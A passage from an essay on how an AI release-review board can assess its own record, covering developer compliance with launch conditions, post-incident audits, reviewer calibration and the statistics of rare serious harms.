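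The board should also count how many of its conditions developers meet. If it approves a launch on the condition that the developer first tests the model with network tools, someone outside the launch team has to confirm that the tests took place and check the results. Developers might, for example, meet 31 of 40 conditions on time, meet five late and never meet four. The board should list those four separately, because they may be the ones that required the most work. It should also note which conditions the developer had already planned to meet, because members could otherwise improve their record by asking for those.

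The hardest measure to collect is whether the board foresaw the harms that occurred. After a serious incident, someone who took no part in the review should compare it with the file, the individual reviews and the published recommendation. What they find will point to different repairs:

- If the recommendation warned of the harm and the developer went ahead, the board's judgement was good but its influence was too weak.
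- If a reviewer warned of it but the recommendation did not, the chairs should change how they write summaries.
- If nobody warned of it although the file contained the evidence, the board may need reviewers with different knowledge.
- If the evidence was missing from the file, the board should ask for it in future and find out whether the developer had it.

A board could score well on this test by warning about everything, so it also has to count the warnings that were not followed by a problem. It can do this using the reviewers' probability estimates. If reviewers gave 50 releases a 10 per cent chance of some problem, about five should have had it.

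Serious harm is too rare for a board's record to show quickly whether it is keeping risk well below its limit. Suppose a board reviews 24 releases a year and sets its limit at a 5 per cent chance of serious harm for each. If every release had a true risk of 2 per cent, the board would have a 62 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm in a year. If every release were at the 5 per cent limit, that chance would still be 29 per cent. A year without serious harm is only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so it is weak evidence that the board is keeping risk well below its limit.

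Reviewers can learn faster by also predicting smaller events that happen more often. They might estimate the chance that a model exceeds its permissions on any customer's network within three months, or that users find a way around a particular safeguard within a week. Such events don't measure the risk of catastrophe, but if reviewers are badly wrong about them, the board has reason to distrust their estimates about more serious events.

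The board will also learn more about its approvals than its objections. If a developer accepts advice not to release a model, nobody finds out what the model would have done in public. When the advice is overruled, the board can find out, so it should follow those releases especially closely and publish the results, even if no harm occurs. One harmless release would not refute a reviewer who had estimated a 30 per cent chance of harm, since that estimate implies a 70 per cent chance of no harm. Ten harmless releases after similar warnings would suggest that the estimates were too high, because that would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if the estimates were right and the cases independent.
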